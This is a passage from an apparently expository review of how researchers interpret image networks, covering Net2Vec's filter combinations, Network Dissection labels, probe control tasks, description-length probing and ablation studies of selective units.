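The effect of adding filters varies considerably between objects, which the averages don't show. Fong and Vedaldi plot conv5's segmentation scores against F for 20 familiar objects. Scores for aeroplanes and sofas keep rising as F increases. Scores for birds and cows peak at a small number of filters and then fall slightly, while those for television monitors fall much further. Scores for bottles and chairs are low throughout and fall as soon as more than one filter is used. Fong and Vedaldi attribute these declines to overfitting, and note that the images of bottles and chairs come from more than one source collection, so the training and validation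 images may differ.

So a peak at a small F doesn't necessarily show that a concept uses few filters, because the extra filters might have helped if there had been more training images. There is a similar doubt about the classification results, where the score levels off at 40 to 50 filters in every layer. Fong and Vedaldi's version of AlexNet has 64 filters in conv1 and 384 in conv3, so 40 to 50 filters is most of conv1 but only about an eighth of conv3. It would be a coincidence if concepts needed the same number of filters in both layers. The limit may instead come from the amount of training data or from the ranking.

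Ranking filters by weight works better in segmentation than in classification. Segmentation thresholds each filter's response to 0 or 1, so a larger weight always means a larger effect at the positions where the filter fires. The classifier instead uses each filter's average response, and these averages can differ in scale. A filter with an average response of 0.1 and a weight of 10 has the same effect as one with an average of 10 and a weight of 0.1, but the ranking would put the first far ahead of the second.

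### Filters that several concepts share

Fong and Vedaldi also asked whether each filter encodes only one concept. They list 13 filters in conv5 that score above 0.15 for more than one concept, on both training and validation images. Three of the 13 match only textures, such as polka-dotted and honeycombed. Texture labels cover the whole image, so the IoU for a texture is the share of the image where the filter fires and doesn't measure how well the filter matches an outline. The table shows the other ten filters and omits textures from filter 248's list.

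| Filter | Concepts, with set IoU on validation images |
|---|---|
| 30 | Elephant 0.31, horse 0.18, cow 0.16 |
| 32 | Swimming pool 0.31, aquarium 0.26, pool table 0.26 |
| 55 | Tunnel 0.21, washer 0.18 |
| 66 | Sheep 0.21, horse 0.21, cow 0.20 |
| 109 | Dog 0.19, cat 0.17 |
| 111 | Silver screen 0.24, TV monitor 0.17, screen 0.17, monitor 0.15 |
| 130 | Cat 0.26, dog 0.15 |
| 176 | Sheep 0.20, dog 0.19, cat 0.17 |
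| 206 | Viaduct 0.17, aqueduct 0.15 |
| 248 | Labyrinth 0.28, bicycle 0.18, steering wheel 0.15 |

None of these filters is exclusive to one concept on Broden's list. Three of them match dogs, and all three match cats about as well or better. Labelling filter 109 "dog" because dogs have the higher score would mean relying on a difference of 0.015.

Most of the groups make sense, however. Filter 111 seems to be shared by "monitor", "TV monitor" and "screen" mainly because Broden uses these near-synonyms for one kind of thing. To Fong and Vedaldi, filter 66 seems to respond to the torso of a farm animal, and filter 248 to circular, swirling patterns. They suggest that such filters may each respond to one coherent thing that people have no ready name for.

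An even simpler explanation for filter 32 may be colour. Swimming pools, aquariums and pool tables usually show a large expanse of blue or green, which is probably what the filter detects. They also appear together on the lists for one filter in conv1 and one in conv2, where filters can respond to little more than colours and simple patterns. The conv1 filter scores 0.25 for aquariums, almost as much as the conv5 filter.

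These cases support Plaut and McClelland's point that a code is local only relative to some set of entities. Filter 66 is shared among horses, sheep and cows, but it might be fairly selective for farm-animal torsos. These cases are only weak evidence for polysemantic units, because even the least related concepts, tunnels and washing machines, share a round, dark opening.

Fong and Vedaldi also count how many concepts have a given filter as their best one. Filter 1 in conv5 is the best filter for 22 concepts, and one filter is the best classifier for more than a hundred. But every concept must have some best filter, so with 682 concepts and 256 filters in conv5, the average filter will be best for about 2.7 concepts however the network works.

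The best filter for a concept can also be poor at detecting it. Filter 1 scores 0.17 for videos and 0.14 for bookcases, which suggests that it responds to rows of things on shelves, but it scores 0.005 for refrigerators and zero for file cabinets. In classification, the filter that is best for more than a hundred concepts has an accuracy of 100% on ski resorts, 50% on elephants and 0% on indoor badminton courts. Figures like these are possible because some concepts, especially scenes, have only a handful of images. The 13 filters with scores above 0.15 are much better evidence of sharing than the long lists.

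### What the weights describe

A concept vector is also meant to describe how the layer encodes a concept. In support of this, Fong and Vedaldi report that the weight a filter receives correlates with its own IoU for the concept. For example, filters that match dogs well by themselves tend to get large positive weights in the vector for "dog". The learned combination is therefore not arbitrary, since its weights partly reflect how well each filter matches the concept alone.

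A filter's IoU and its weight need not agree completely. The grass filter in the earlier example has an IoU of zero but the largest weight of the three. Duplicate filters can cause the opposite mismatch. Suppose a fourth filter fires at exactly the same positions as A. The mask would be the same whether the weights were 1 for A and 0 for its copy, 0 for A and 1 for the copy, or a half for each. Training might therefore give one of the two filters no weight, even though their IoUs are equal.

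This also shows why the probe's weights, which are fitted to human labels, can't establish which filters AlexNet uses. Its later layers might rely on the copy and not on A, and Net2Vec wouldn't detect this because Fong and Vedaldi never remove a filter to see what the network loses.

The weights also depend on the training pictures. In the example, the grass filter helps because the false positives lie on grass, and it would not help if the dog stood on a carpet. Schwalbe and colleagues tested how much real concept vectors depend on the background. They trained vectors for 20 kinds of object on ordinary photographs, using seven newer networks. They then cut objects out of test photographs and pasted them onto ten kinds of background.

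Nearly every object was harder to segment in front of machinery than in front of random backgrounds. IoU fell by 13% for dogs and 35% for bicycles. Clutter alone could explain this, but the effect of indoor backgrounds depended on the object. They raised IoU by 8% for cats and lowered it by 19% for cows and 23% for trains, which suggests that the vectors also encode an object's usual surroundings as evidence for it.

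Classification vectors may depend on the surroundings even more, because the classifier averages over the whole image and cannot separate an object from what is around it. In Fong and Vedaldi's plot of the conv5 classification vectors, birds and aeroplanes lay together, and cats and dogs lay together, away from the farm animals. They attributed this to shared settings, such as the sky or the inside of a house.

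Schwalbe and colleagues then retrained their vectors on objects with randomised backgrounds. The vectors changed considerably and generally performed better in unfamiliar settings, so at least some of the dependence on background had come from the pictures used to train the probe. Where a weakness remains after such retraining, the researchers take it as a sign of bias in the network itself.

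## How much of the gain comes from the probe and not the network?

Net2Vec's combinations outscore single filters for most concepts, but that alone doesn't show that AlexNet encodes those concepts in combinations. A probe with 256 weights has advantages over one filter however the network encodes concepts. It has far more ways to fit the labels than a choice among 256 filters, so it can memorise its training images. It can also assemble a concept from parts and surroundings that the network never combines, and mark a larger area than one thresholded filter.

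### Memorising the training images

With enough weights, a linear probe can fit labels that mean nothing. In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how often this happens. Suppose each of N points is a list of n numbers, and we give every point a yes-or-no label. There are 2^N ways to do so. By Cover's theorem, as *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states it, a weighted sum of the n numbers can reproduce

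2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, n−1)]

of these labellings, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The points must be in general position, which roughly means that they don't line up by accident. If the probe also has a constant, we count it as one more number, equal to 1 for every point.

For four points at the corners of a square and a probe with a constant, n is 3 and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The probe can't fit the two labellings that give opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different ones.

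Net2Vec's classifier has 256 weights and a constant, so n is 257. It can fit any labelling of up to 257 images in general position. It can fit exactly half of the labellings of 514 images, because the share is always one half for 2n images, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains. By Cover's formula, the share falls from about 99.9% for 450 images to about 0.02% for 600.

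A perfect score on a few hundred training images would therefore be poor evidence about the network. Real activations are less varied than random points, and fewer labellings are separable when the points are not in general position, as *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes. This matters a lot in the segmentation task, where each filter fires at 0.5% of positions, so an average of 1.3 of the 256 filters fire at any one position. Where none fires, the probe can't mark the position, whatever its weights are.

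Memorising can't explain Net2Vec's reported gains, because Fong and Vedaldi score the probes on validation images. Memorising one photograph's label doesn't help a probe classify another, so a probe trained on random labels would get about 50% of new images right, however well it fitted the training images. (This assumes that the training and validation sets don't share near-duplicates, such as two shots of the same room.) On new images, memorising makes the combined classifier less accurate. In conv5, Fong and Vedaldi found that the combined classifier did worse than a single filter on 133 concepts, 103 of which appeared in at most 20 training images.

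### Assembling a concept from parts

Testing a probe on validation images doesn't rule out that the probe assembled the concept from parts and surroundings, because these appear in the validation images too. A probe could add up the outputs of the six lamp units that Zhou and colleagues found and detect lamps in new photographs, even if the network had no feature for lamps in general.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the same ambiguity in language models. Suppose a probe needs several neurons to detect the names of athletes. The model might represent "athlete" with a combination of neurons that each respond to many unrelated things, or it might have a separate neuron for each sport. In the second case, only one of the neurons should fire for a given athlete, so a researcher can check which neurons fire together. But the check fails for a concept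 that requires several features at once, such as a living female footballer. Neurons for "living", "female" and "plays football" would all fire for her, and so would neurons that jointly represented the whole concept.

Net2Vec's concept vectors show how hard it is to separate the probe's contribution from the network's. In the classification task, the vector for "bedroom" has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the vector for "headboard", 0.85 with "bed" and 0.84 with "pillow", where 1 would mean the same direction. The bedroom probe may be detecting bedrooms by their furniture. But the vectors could be similar even if the network had a separate feature for bedrooms, because most photographs of headboards show bedrooms, so the probes learned from much the same pictures.

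AlexNet's later layers could form the same combination as the probe, but the probe's success doesn't show that they do.

### The ceiling on a thresholded filter

The ceiling that the 0.5% threshold puts on a single filter's score for colours applies to every large concept. To derive it, suppose the collection has P positions and the concept fills a share p of them, where p is more than 0.005. The filter's mask covers 0.005P positions by construction, so the mask and the concept can't share more than that. Together they cover at least the concept's own pP positions. Therefore

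IoU ≤ 0.005P / pP = 0.005/p.

Set IoU leaves out images without the concept, but this doesn't raise the upper bound, because those images add nothing to the concept's area or to the overlap. The bound is only approximate on validation images, since a filter may fire a little more or less often there than in the whole collection.

For a concept that fills 6% of all pixels, the ceiling is about 0.08. Even a perfect detector, a filter whose response is higher at every position inside the concept than at any position outside it, would score no more than that, because the threshold discards eleven twelfths of the concept. The sum of twelve filters that each fire on a different twelfth would score 1, so twelve partial detectors would score far higher on this test than one perfect detector.

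With F filters, the ceiling rises to F × 0.005/p, until it reaches 1. A large concept's score can therefore rise over the first dozen filters just because the mask can grow. This may partly explain why colours need 128 filters in Fong and Vedaldi's segmentation results, while parts need only 8. It can't be the whole explanation, because materials can also fill large areas, yet their scores peak at 8 filters.

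The threshold also leaves many pictures without any mask. In conv5, a filter marks fewer than one position per picture on average. Fong and Vedaldi found that the best single filter has an IoU of zero on many individual pictures of its concept, often because no response passed the threshold. They take this as a sign that the filter doesn't fire strongly and consistently on the concept. But the threshold depends on the whole collection, not on the concept, so a filter could respond more to a dog than to anything else in a picture and still mark nothing.

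*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises *Network Dissection*'s cut-off of 0.04 as surprisingly low and unexplained. The ceiling doesn't justify 0.04 in particular, but it does mean that a stricter cut-off would exclude more concepts. No concept that fills more than 12.5% of the pixels can reach 0.04, and none that fills more than 2.5% can reach 0.20. When Fong and Vedaldi count detectors in this way, they require 0.20 from combinations but only 0.04 from single filters.

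Fitting a separate threshold for each pair of filter and concept on the training images would fix this. The perfect filter in the example would then score 1, but this adds one fitted number. Net2Vec's classification task already avoids the problem, because a classifier with a single filter learns its own weight and constant. Agrawal and colleagues avoided it by using average precision, which needs no threshold. In both comparisons, using many filters still worked better than using one, so the ceiling explains only part of the gain.

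### Choosing among filters

Picking the best single filter is also a kind of fitting. Suppose we use each of 256 uninformative filters to classify 100 images, half of which contain a dog. If the filters' errors are independent, the best filter will be right about 64% of the time by chance. Its accuracy will fall back to about 50% on new images, so this selection effect doesn't inflate Net2Vec's validation scores.

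Choosing one filter allows far less freedom to fit the data than learning a weight for every filter. A single filter with an adjustable threshold can divide 514 images into "yes" and "no" in at most 1,028 ways, so 256 such filters allow at most 263,168 ways, or about 2^18. By Cover's result, a weighted sum of the filters allows 2^513 ways. The weighted sum therefore needs many more images to find weights that work on new ones. For rare concepts, validation scores are likely to favour the single filter, and Net2Vec may understate what a combination could do.

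### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure what a probe can do by itself. They used ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained probes to identify parts of speech from these numbers, with 45 tags such as "singular noun". They also created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this task only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

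| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large non-linear one learns random tags nearly as well as real ones. Even the ordinary linear probe gets 71.2% of the random tags right. Hewitt and Liang also found that the non-linear probe often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. They suspect that it detected "proper name" and "looks plural" separately and assembled the label from the two itself.

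*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That seems too strong if "encodes" means that the network has combined the parts of the concept. A probe might easily learn to add up a few useful parts but have difficulty memorising thousands of arbitrary labels. It would then be selective even though the probe itself had combined the parts.

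### Do image studies use these controls?

Few studies of image networks use the stronger control, and recent ones mostly use a weaker one. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) shuffles the training labels but not the test labels. With 1,000 classes, chance is 0.1%, and the probes score between 0.02% and 0.20%. *To See or To Please* (2026) gives random yes-or-no labels to 1,000 internal states of models that answer questions about pictures. The probes average about 48%, and no layer gets above 53%. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports low scores with shuffled labels, such as 4.7% to 6.1% for telling dog breeds apart.

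These checks can reveal a leak between training and test data, but they are a poor measure of the probe's power. If every image has its own random label, nothing learned from the training images can help with the test images, so even a very powerful probe would score at chance. Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words occur in both sets. In contrast, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) includes tasks about short word sequences in which the training and test sets share no sequences, so the control probe can't predict anything and its score is negative. Selectivity is then higher than the real probe's own score.

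*Cosine Misleads* (2026) uses random labels to compare two positions in the same model's processing. It assigns a random answer, A to D, to each of 191 questions about images and trains control probes on those answers. At the first position, probes trained on the real answers beat the controls by more than 25 percentage points in all five versions of the model. At the second, they beat them by less than 10. The contrast suggests that the answer is easier to read at the first position, but it can't show whether the probe had to assemble it.

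A closer visual counterpart to Hewitt and Liang's control would attach the random labels to something that recurs across images. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a control of this kind for language models. It gives the same random label to all states from a given position in a chain of reasoning, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. With Broden, one could choose half of its 468 kinds of scene at random and treat them as a concept. The concept might include kitchens, deserts and car parks but not bedrooms, beaches or airports, and nobody would expect a network to have a feature for it.

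Cover's formula suggests that a linear probe might do well even on invented concepts. If each kind of scene formed one tight cluster of activations, the probe would have only 468 points to separate, and it could correctly separate about 98% of all random divisions of them. It would also succeed on new photographs, because they would fall into the same clusters. Real scenes overlap, so actual scores would be lower. How much lower matters because, if combining filters helped as much for invented concepts as for real ones, the gain would be weak evidence of how the network encodes the real ones.

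### Untrained networks and description length

Another baseline runs the same probe on a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang tried this with a version of ELMo that kept the trained word representations but processed the sentence with an untrained network. The linear probe still identified 96.3% of parts of speech, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for the two trained layers, so training the sentence-processing layers added less than one percentage point. The untrained version was less selective, at 20.6 against 26.0 and 31.4, which suggests that the probe relied more on recognising individual words.

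Fong and Vedaldi don't test an untrained AlexNet. That test would be especially informative for colours, because even random filters pass on a lot of information about colour. If combining random filters also raised the scores for colours several times over, the trained network's gain would mostly come from the threshold and the fitting of weights.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the network's activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first batch uncompressed. Alice and Bob then train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all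 the labels. If the probe gives the correct label a probability q, sending that label takes −log₂ q bits, so a label predicted with 90% confidence takes 0.15 bits and an even guess between two options takes 1. The total is small if the probe learns the right rule from few examples.

On ELMo's word layer, which ignores context, their probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But sending the random tags took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones. Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another experiment, accuracy on parts of speech was 97.8% for ELMo's first trained layer and 95.7% for a randomised one, while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

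Voita and Titov also use a version in which Alice sends the probe itself. This suits the comparison between one filter and many because it counts the bits needed to describe a more complex probe. Naming one filter out of 256 takes 8 bits, and naming a set of sixteen takes about 83, before counting the weights. Suppose that using sixteen filters lowers the average code length of a label from 0.6 to 0.4 bits. With 1,000 images, this saves 200 bits. The longer list of filters takes up 75 of them, leaving 125 for the extra weights. With 100 images, it saves only 20 bits, so the single filter gives the shorter description. The result therefore depends explicitly on the amount of data.

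### Are weaker probes better probes?

Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour simple probes. If a representation loses no information about its input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it, so its success doesn't show how the network arranged the information. Such a probe could find dogs in the raw pixels. However, Hewitt and Liang don't recommend linear probes for every task. On a task about which words in a sentence depend on which others, non-linear probes reached 92.3% or more, while the simpler kind reached 89.0%. Some of the information may be present in a form that the simpler probe can't use.

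*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues instead for using the strongest probe available. No probe can extract information that isn't in the representation, so a better probe gives a closer estimate of how much the representation contains. The paper also objects to how Hewitt and Liang build control tasks. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. That is a different problem from working out a word's role in a sentence.

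Later results support part of this objection. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* reports negative selectivity for two properties of sentence structure. The random labels were easier to learn than the true ones because these properties depend more on context than on the identity of the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that gets 74.48% of random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggest the opposite. One explanation is that the representation itself contains the word's identity, so the control doesn't measure the probe alone.

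The two sides are partly answering different questions. Measuring how much a layer reveals about dogs calls for a strong probe, while testing whether one unit is enough requires restricting the probe to one unit. To compare single units with combinations, it makes more sense to vary how many units the probe can use and measure how its score changes than to argue for one correct probe strength.

### Scores against the number of units

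Gurnee and colleagues do this with k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers with at most k non-zero weights. They tested more than 100 features, such as "this text is in French", in seven language models. To choose the neurons, they train a probe, keep the neurons with the largest weights, retrain on those, and repeat with a smaller k, from 256 down to 1. This resembles Net2Vec's procedure, except that they update the ranking at every step. For small k, they can also use an algorithm that provably finds the best set, so a poor choice of neurons can't explain a poor score.

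They found some concepts encoded by single neurons and others by combinations. Single neurons detected French text or a particular programming language almost by themselves. For the phrase "social security", they show three neurons that each also fired on many unrelated phrases, but whose summed activations separated this phrase from nearly everything else. Needing several neurons to detect a concept doesn't always mean superposition, however. A larger model may replace one neuron for capitalised words with separate neurons for abbreviations, shouting and constants in computer code, and a probe for capital letters then needs several of them.

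In image networks, *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) comes closest to this design. It studies a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that divides an image into patches, and measures how many units in each block are needed to recognise each of 100 classes. It ranks the units and fits the probe on a random half of 5,000 images, tests on the other half, and then swaps the halves. The score is the probability that a random image of the class gets a higher response than a random image from the other classes, so it needs no threshold and guessing gives 0.5. In the early blocks of the unpruned network, the best unit scored 0.782 on average and eight units scored 0.884, so one unit achieved nearly three quarters of the eight units' improvement over chance.

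That gap is real but much smaller than the fourfold gains for colours in Net2Vec. The tasks and networks differ, so the ceiling on single filters may not explain all of the difference. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) also compares one component with five on several image collections, but its components are learned directions rather than the network's own units.

### What a fair comparison would look like

A fair test would fit thresholds with the same flexibility for one unit as for many. For each concept, researchers would choose the best set of 1, 2, 4, 8 or more units on training images, use a second group of images to decide how many units to include, and report scores on a third. They would then repeat the test with an untrained network and with invented concepts, such as the random collection of scenes. If adding units raised scores more for real concepts in the trained network than in either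 control, it would be hard to attribute the extra gain to the probe.

Net2Vec's classification curves partly answer this question. They measure accuracy on validation images, and the single-filter classifier has its own constant, so neither memorising nor the ceiling can explain why one filter falls short. Average accuracy in conv5 still rises as filters are added, up to about 15 for scenes and about 50 for most other categories. The single-filter accuracy may be slightly too low, because Fong and Vedaldi keep the filter with the largest weight, which isn't always the best one.

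But the curves can't rule out that the probe assembles the concepts itself, and the conv1 results suggest that this matters. The best single filter in conv1 detects cats, dogs, horses and cows no better than chance, yet the combination equals or beats the best filter about as often in conv1 as in conv5. Few people would conclude that conv1 encodes bedrooms or horses. The probe is probably adding up colours and textures that tend to accompany them, and it could be doing the same with conv5's richer filters.

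## What does a concept label on a single unit still tell us?

A weighted combination of filters usually detects a concept better than any single filter, but researchers still label filters one at a time because the labels are quick to make and easy to read. A label could mean that the filter can detect the concept on its own, that it responds only to that concept, or that the network uses it, and how useful the label is depends on which of these we mean.

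### What the strongest images leave out

Most labels come from the images, or parts of images, where a unit responds most strongly. Fong and Vedaldi looked at weaker examples too. They scored the best single filter for a concept on each picture separately, set aside the many pictures with an IoU of zero, ranked the rest by score, and showed one picture from each tenth of the list. They did the same for the learned combination of filters. For dogs and aeroplanes, the combination's masks made sense in most of these pictures, even near the bottom of the list, while the single filter's masks were readable only towards the top. The top pictures alone would therefore give little reason to prefer the combination.

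Gale and colleagues found that 59 of the 60 images that most strongly activate one unit in AlexNet's fc6 layer, the first after the convolutional layers, are Monarch butterflies. Under the procedure Zhou's group used in 2014, this unit would be labeled a butterfly detector. But the image collection contains 1,241 Monarchs, so the top 60 images include only about 5% of them, and 72 Monarchs don't activate the unit at all. Lowering the activation threshold includes more Monarchs but also lets in other images. At the threshold that best balances missed Monarchs against false detections, around 99% of the images that pass show something else.

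The unit is more useful than that figure suggests. Gale and colleagues also report its informedness, which is the share of butterflies above the threshold minus the share of other images above it. The unit scores 0.82, as it would if 90% of the butterflies and 8% of the other images were above the threshold. But the collection has about 580 other images for every Monarch, so the other images above the threshold would then outnumber the butterflies above it by about fifty to one.

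In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe a similar unit much more favourably. They studied a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One unit in its last convolutional layer responds to aeroplanes, although the network was not given labels for aeroplanes during training. On ImageNet photographs, a simple threshold on this unit's activation separates aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the percentage of aeroplanes and the percentage of other objects classified correctly.

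By the same measure, the butterfly unit would score 91%. So the unit that Gale and colleagues refuse to call a detector scores higher than the aeroplane unit, which Bau and colleagues present as one. The aeroplane unit did face a harder test, though, because its photographs came from a collection its network had not trained on. Most of the disagreement comes from how rare the objects are. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are aeroplanes. If the aeroplane unit missed aeroplanes at the same rate as it responded to other things, about 99% of the ImageNet photographs above its threshold would also be false alarms.

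Gale and colleagues accept that the meaning of "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They consider it reasonable to require that, at some threshold, a unit have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. This makes sense for someone who wants to use the unit to find butterflies in a large collection. It is less relevant to how the network works, because later layers can combine the unit's weak evidence with evidence from other units.

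A unit's label can also depend on the method used to choose it. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers computer-generated images designed to excite a unit and asked whether the images had an object in common. For one conv5 unit, the volunteers said "dogs", and the photograph that activated the unit most strongly was of a flat-coated retriever. But the class that activated it most strongly on average was "monitor". Such agreement was unusual, as at least 80% of volunteers saw a common object for only 4.3% of conv5 units, compared with 59.3% of units in the output layer, where each unit stands for one class.

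Network Dissection avoids some of these problems by scoring a unit over the whole collection, but its labels don't always apply to other datasets. Gale and colleagues took the units with the highest dissection scores for "bus" in three networks and tested them on ImageNet. The units responded more to buses than to other things on average, but at least one of them had no buses among the 60 images that activated it most.

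### Many units with the same label

A results page from MIT CSAIL, where researchers developed Network Dissection, lists the best label for each of the 384 units in one network's conv3 layer. Only 101 units pass the threshold of 0.04, and they have 38 different labels. Ten are "grid" units, nine are "grass" units and seven are "tree" units. Of the 101, 81 share their label with at least one other unit. Another nine units match grass better than any other concept but score below the threshold.

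The nine grass units that pass have IoUs between 0.04 and 0.08. Even at 0.08, only 8% of the pixels covered by the unit's mask or the grass are covered by both. The scores are low partly because the threshold on responses limits the IoU that any unit can reach for something as widespread as grass.

We can't tell from the shared label whether the nine units do the same job. They could be near-copies, and the network could then lose one without much harm. Or one might fire on lawns, another on tall dry grass and a third on any fine green texture, and a combination would then find much more grass than any of them alone. To tell these cases apart, we would have to compare where the units fire, or remove them and see what changes.

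### Are selective units the important ones?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the units that respond most selectively are also the ones a network needs most. They studied a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero for every image and measured how much worse the network did. Fixing units at their average response did more damage than setting them to zero, so the measured damage depends partly on what replaces the unit's response.

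Their measure of class selectivity is

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average response to the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average response to all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on the other classes scores 0.5.

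Removing more selective units did not generally do more damage. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 (1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly). In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than the others.

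Morcos and colleagues conclude that methods based on studying highly selective units may be misleading. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2019) also found that such units are not critical to how well a network does on new images. But class selectivity is an imperfect measure of what a concept label describes. With 1,000 classes, a unit that responds equally to two of them and to nothing else scores 0.998, so a score close to 1 doesn't mean that the unit responds to only one class. Morcos and colleagues also point out that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as a wheel or a patch of snow. Most of Network Dissection's labels name features of this kind.

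### The damage to single classes

Measuring damage over all classes together can also hide a large loss on one class. If removing a unit lowered the accuracy on one class by 50 points and didn't affect 364 others, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.14 points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore measured the damage to each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They used AlexNet and ResNet18, a newer and deeper network, and trained each on ImageNet and on photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

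One conv5 unit in the AlexNet that classifies scenes responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfall scenes by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, but no single removal in the three plotted layers lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

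When a unit is removed, one of the 365 classes will always lose the most accuracy, even if the unit has no special connection with it. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by removing random directions from the same layer in the same way. The most affected class generally lost less accuracy than when they removed a unit, so chance can't account for the whole effect.

These results fit with those of Morcos and colleagues. The more selective a unit was, the less its removal reduced overall accuracy, but the more it reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class. Selective units matter a lot to a few classes, while units that respond to many things have a small effect on many classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units were important to most classes, some to particular classes and some to none.

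The explanation works less well for CIFAR-10. The dataset has ten classes, so a 50-point drop in accuracy on one class would lower overall accuracy by five points, which would be hard to miss. Yet Morcos and colleagues found no link between selectivity and importance in the later layers of networks trained on it either. Perhaps several units do the same job, so removing any one has little effect.

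Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups. For each class, they started with the conv5 unit whose removal did the most damage, then removed the next most damaging, and so on. Removing five units lowered accuracy on a class by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing the same number of random units changed very little. So even where one unit makes a large difference, recognising the class also depends on several others.

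### How a scene class depends on its units

Bau and colleagues ran a similar experiment on their VGG-16 and also tested whether the important units are enough on their own. For each kind of scene, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the network's ability to tell that scene from all others. They ranked the units on training images and used different images to measure the effect of removing groups of units, so the damage can't come from picking units that happened to matter for a few photographs.

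The four units most important for recognizing ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered ski-resort accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing gives 50%). The table shows the effect of removing larger groups.

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (guessing: 50%) | Accuracy on all 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
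| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The results were similar for other scenes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units left its accuracy at 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. The network therefore encodes a kind of scene in a small combination of units, about 4% of the layer. For ski resorts, the labels make that combination easy to understand, because snow, mountains, houses and trees are what a person would expect to see there.

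This is good evidence that the network uses the snow unit to recognise ski resorts. Like Gonzalez-Garcia's ablations for whole objects, it is weaker evidence about how the network encodes the part, which here is snow, because several other units might also respond to snow and still provide that information after the most important one is removed.

Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes tend to match concepts better than units important to one class or none. This makes sense if the best-matching units detect parts that many scenes share, such as trees, which help to identify parks, forests and ski resorts. Looking for units devoted to a single class could therefore miss some of the units with the most accurate labels.

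### Networks trained to be less selective

Removing a unit from a finished network shows how much that network relies on it. It doesn't show whether the network needed to develop such a unit, because the other units learned their jobs while it was there. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, approached this question by changing how selective the units became during training. They trained networks to minimise

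loss = classification error − α × average selectivity,

using nearly the same measure of selectivity as before. A negative α penalises selective units, a positive α rewards them, and an α of zero gives ordinary training. They left out the output layer, whose units have to be selective, and trained 20 networks for each setting.

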